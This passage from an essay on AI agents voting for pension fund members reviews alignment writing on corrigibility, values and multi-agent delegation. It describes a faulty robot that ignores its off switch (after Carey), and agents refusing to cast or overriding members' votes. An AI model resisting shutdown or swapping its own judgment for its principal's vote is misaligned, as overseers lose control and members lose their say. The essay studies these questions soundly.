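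That advice is sensible for orders Maya has given, but she has given none on emissions, so it doesn't tell the agent how to vote. A thin record also contains few orders to use in the trial period. The advice still gives the agent a reason to follow a clear instruction it finds puzzling, or to ask about it before the deadline.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a machine can be wrong in ways its own checks don't cover. In one of his examples, a robot has a 10 per cent chance of having a sign error in its reward function, and half the time that error leads to a loss of 50 for the human. The error therefore gives her a 5 per cent chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5, while the most she can gain in any round is 2. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respect it, because the faulty robot calculates that it should carry on.

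If the switch works regardless of what the robot calculates, the human can get an average of 0.9. She tells the robot to take the safe action, worth 1, and switches it off if it does anything else. This fails if the robot can bypass the switch. Carey argues that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button, because they assume the designers have already got the robot's model right.

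A fund can apply this directly by letting Maya cancel a vote or dismiss her agent through ordinary software that the model can't overrule. That protects her against all three kinds of agent, but only if she looks at the vote before the ballot closes.

### Preferences, values and roles

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. He finds a problem with each of the first five. A system may take instructions too literally, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Intentions can be irrational or harmful. A person's choices fit many sets of preferences and reveal little about situations she has never faced. Her choices may also reflect hardship, because people with few opportunities can learn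 to want less. Someone with informed preferences can still want to hurt others. And an act such as theft can be in a person's interest but wrong.

Gabriel prefers values, meaning principles about what the system ought to do. These can combine a person's directions with limits on harm, as in John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks the main task is to find fair principles they can still endorse, not to identify the one true moral theory.

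But voting is already one fair way for people who disagree to reach a decision. If agents apply a set of moral principles before they vote, they filter members' views before the count, using principles the members may have had no say in. Gabriel's concern about some people imposing their values on others is therefore a reason to leave Maya's vote alone. His case for moral limits is stronger when a system acts directly on the world, because no later step weighs its user's wishes against anyone else's.

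Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think matching preferences is reasonable only in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Over longer periods, a person's values can change for reasons other than learning something new, which makes it unclear which values a system should serve. They propose that each system follow standards that fit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the standards for a good assistant.

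For voting agents, such standards might require following clear instructions, keeping records private, refusing payment from companies on the ballot, and reporting every vote. Members who disagree about emissions could still accept all of these. It is harder to settle what the agent should do when its principal has said nothing. Burke and Cruger held the same office for the same city but disagreed about what it required, so naming the agent's role doesn't settle what standard it should meet.

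Who takes part in the negotiation also matters. Suppliers have a stake in the emissions proposal. If they help write the rules, they could ask agents to give weight to their interests, and Maya's vote would then partly serve people she might want to vote against. A reasonable compromise is to let everyone affected help set the rules on honesty and privacy, but let the principals decide how to vote.

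### Principals who would harm others

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses whether developers should consider only an assistant's user or other people as well. For most tasks, they should clearly consider other people too. For example, an assistant shouldn't help its user commit fraud, even if she sincerely wants to.

Votes are harder because almost any contested result harms somebody. A small supplier might lose its contract if the emissions figures are published, and its neighbours might face more pollution if they are kept private. An agent that applied the harm principle strictly would have to abstain on much of the ballot.

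Limits on the agent's methods are easier to defend, because they protect the ballot without favouring either side of the proposal. Whatever Maya says, the agent shouldn't lie to other members' agents, threaten anyone, or cast votes it has no authority to cast.

Limits on which votes an agent will cast need more care. Suppose Maya tells her agent to vote yes, and her only reason is that the reports would ruin a supplier whose owner she hates. The agent could refuse, tell her why, and leave her to vote for herself. If it voted no instead, it would be using her vote to oppose what she asked for.

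Refusals can also decide a result. Suppose all 1,000 members use agents, and 520 support a proposal while 480 oppose it. If the agents refuse to cast the votes of a tenth of the supporters because of the reasons those members gave, the proposal gets 468 votes and loses. Agents should therefore refuse early enough for members to vote themselves. If a proposal would break the law, the fund can keep it off the ballot, which is fairer than having agents block votes on only one side.

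A lawful proposal can still be gravely wrong, for example if it would strip a minority of protection from abuse. A human proxy might refuse to vote for such a proposal, and a developer could reasonably design an agent to do the same. But the developer should publish this limit in advance so that people can choose another agent.

### Many people and many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort cases by the number of people and AI systems involved. In single/single delegation, one person relies on one system. In multi/single, many people rely on one system, and in multi/multi, many people rely on many systems. They observe that most technical safety research has focused on single/single delegation. They argue that this arrangement won't last, because once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, other people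 will want a share of control over it, and its makers and their rivals will have reasons to copy it.

Critch and Krueger's classification is useful for pension ballots, although their subject is human extinction. A fund with 1,000 agents looks like a multi/multi case, with many people and many AI systems. If all the agents run on one model and share its errors, the fund may behave more like a multi/single case, with many people and one AI system. Critch and Krueger note that it can be useful to view the same technology both as several systems and as one.

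Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether people will manage many AI systems safely. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. Pessimists can point to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which resulted from competing investors using trading algorithms. Critch and Krueger don't predict which view will prove right, but they recommend working on the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before society needs the answers.

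Voting has one advantage over a stock market, which is that it already has a rule for settling conflicts. Agents can't set off a chain of reactions among themselves if they only fill in ballots, but they can react to one another if they also discuss proposals or trade votes. Counting the votes accurately doesn't correct a bad deal that agents made beforehand.

Critch and Krueger also name three abilities that people need to keep: understanding what a system will do, instructing it, and regaining control if these fail. Maya loses the third when the ballot closes, because she can't take back her agent's vote even if she dismisses the agent. She therefore depends more on understanding and instructing it beforehand than the user of an ordinary assistant does.

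### What developers' rules leave open

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Within those limits, a model should follow the intent behind a request. If the request is unclear, it should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. It shouldn't steer users towards an agenda of its own. It should also refuse to help with certain serious harms, no matter who asks.

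Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also directs Claude to trust businesses and users to different degrees. Claude should consider a user's immediate request, deeper goals and wellbeing, and respect her right to make decisions about her own life. It should also weigh possible harm to people outside the conversation, and may decline to help. It should by default keep its opinions on contested political questions to itself.

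These rules deal fairly well with the disloyal agent, and they require the mistaken one to ask. They don't settle whether an agent should follow the delegate rule or the trustee rule when Maya hasn't replied by the deadline. Respect for her decisions supports casting the vote the agent predicts she would cast, but concern for her wellbeing could support a different one. It is also hard to treat a vote as a decision about her own life, because its purpose is to affect other people.

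Another problem arises if the fund builds the agent, because the fund's instructions generally rank above Maya's. The fund could tell every agent to follow the board's recommendation unless a member objects. Anthropic's constitution doesn't let businesses turn Claude against users' basic interests, but a default in favour of the board might not count as doing so.

A model can also keep its political views out of a conversation more easily than out of Maya's ballot, where views it never states may still decide her vote.
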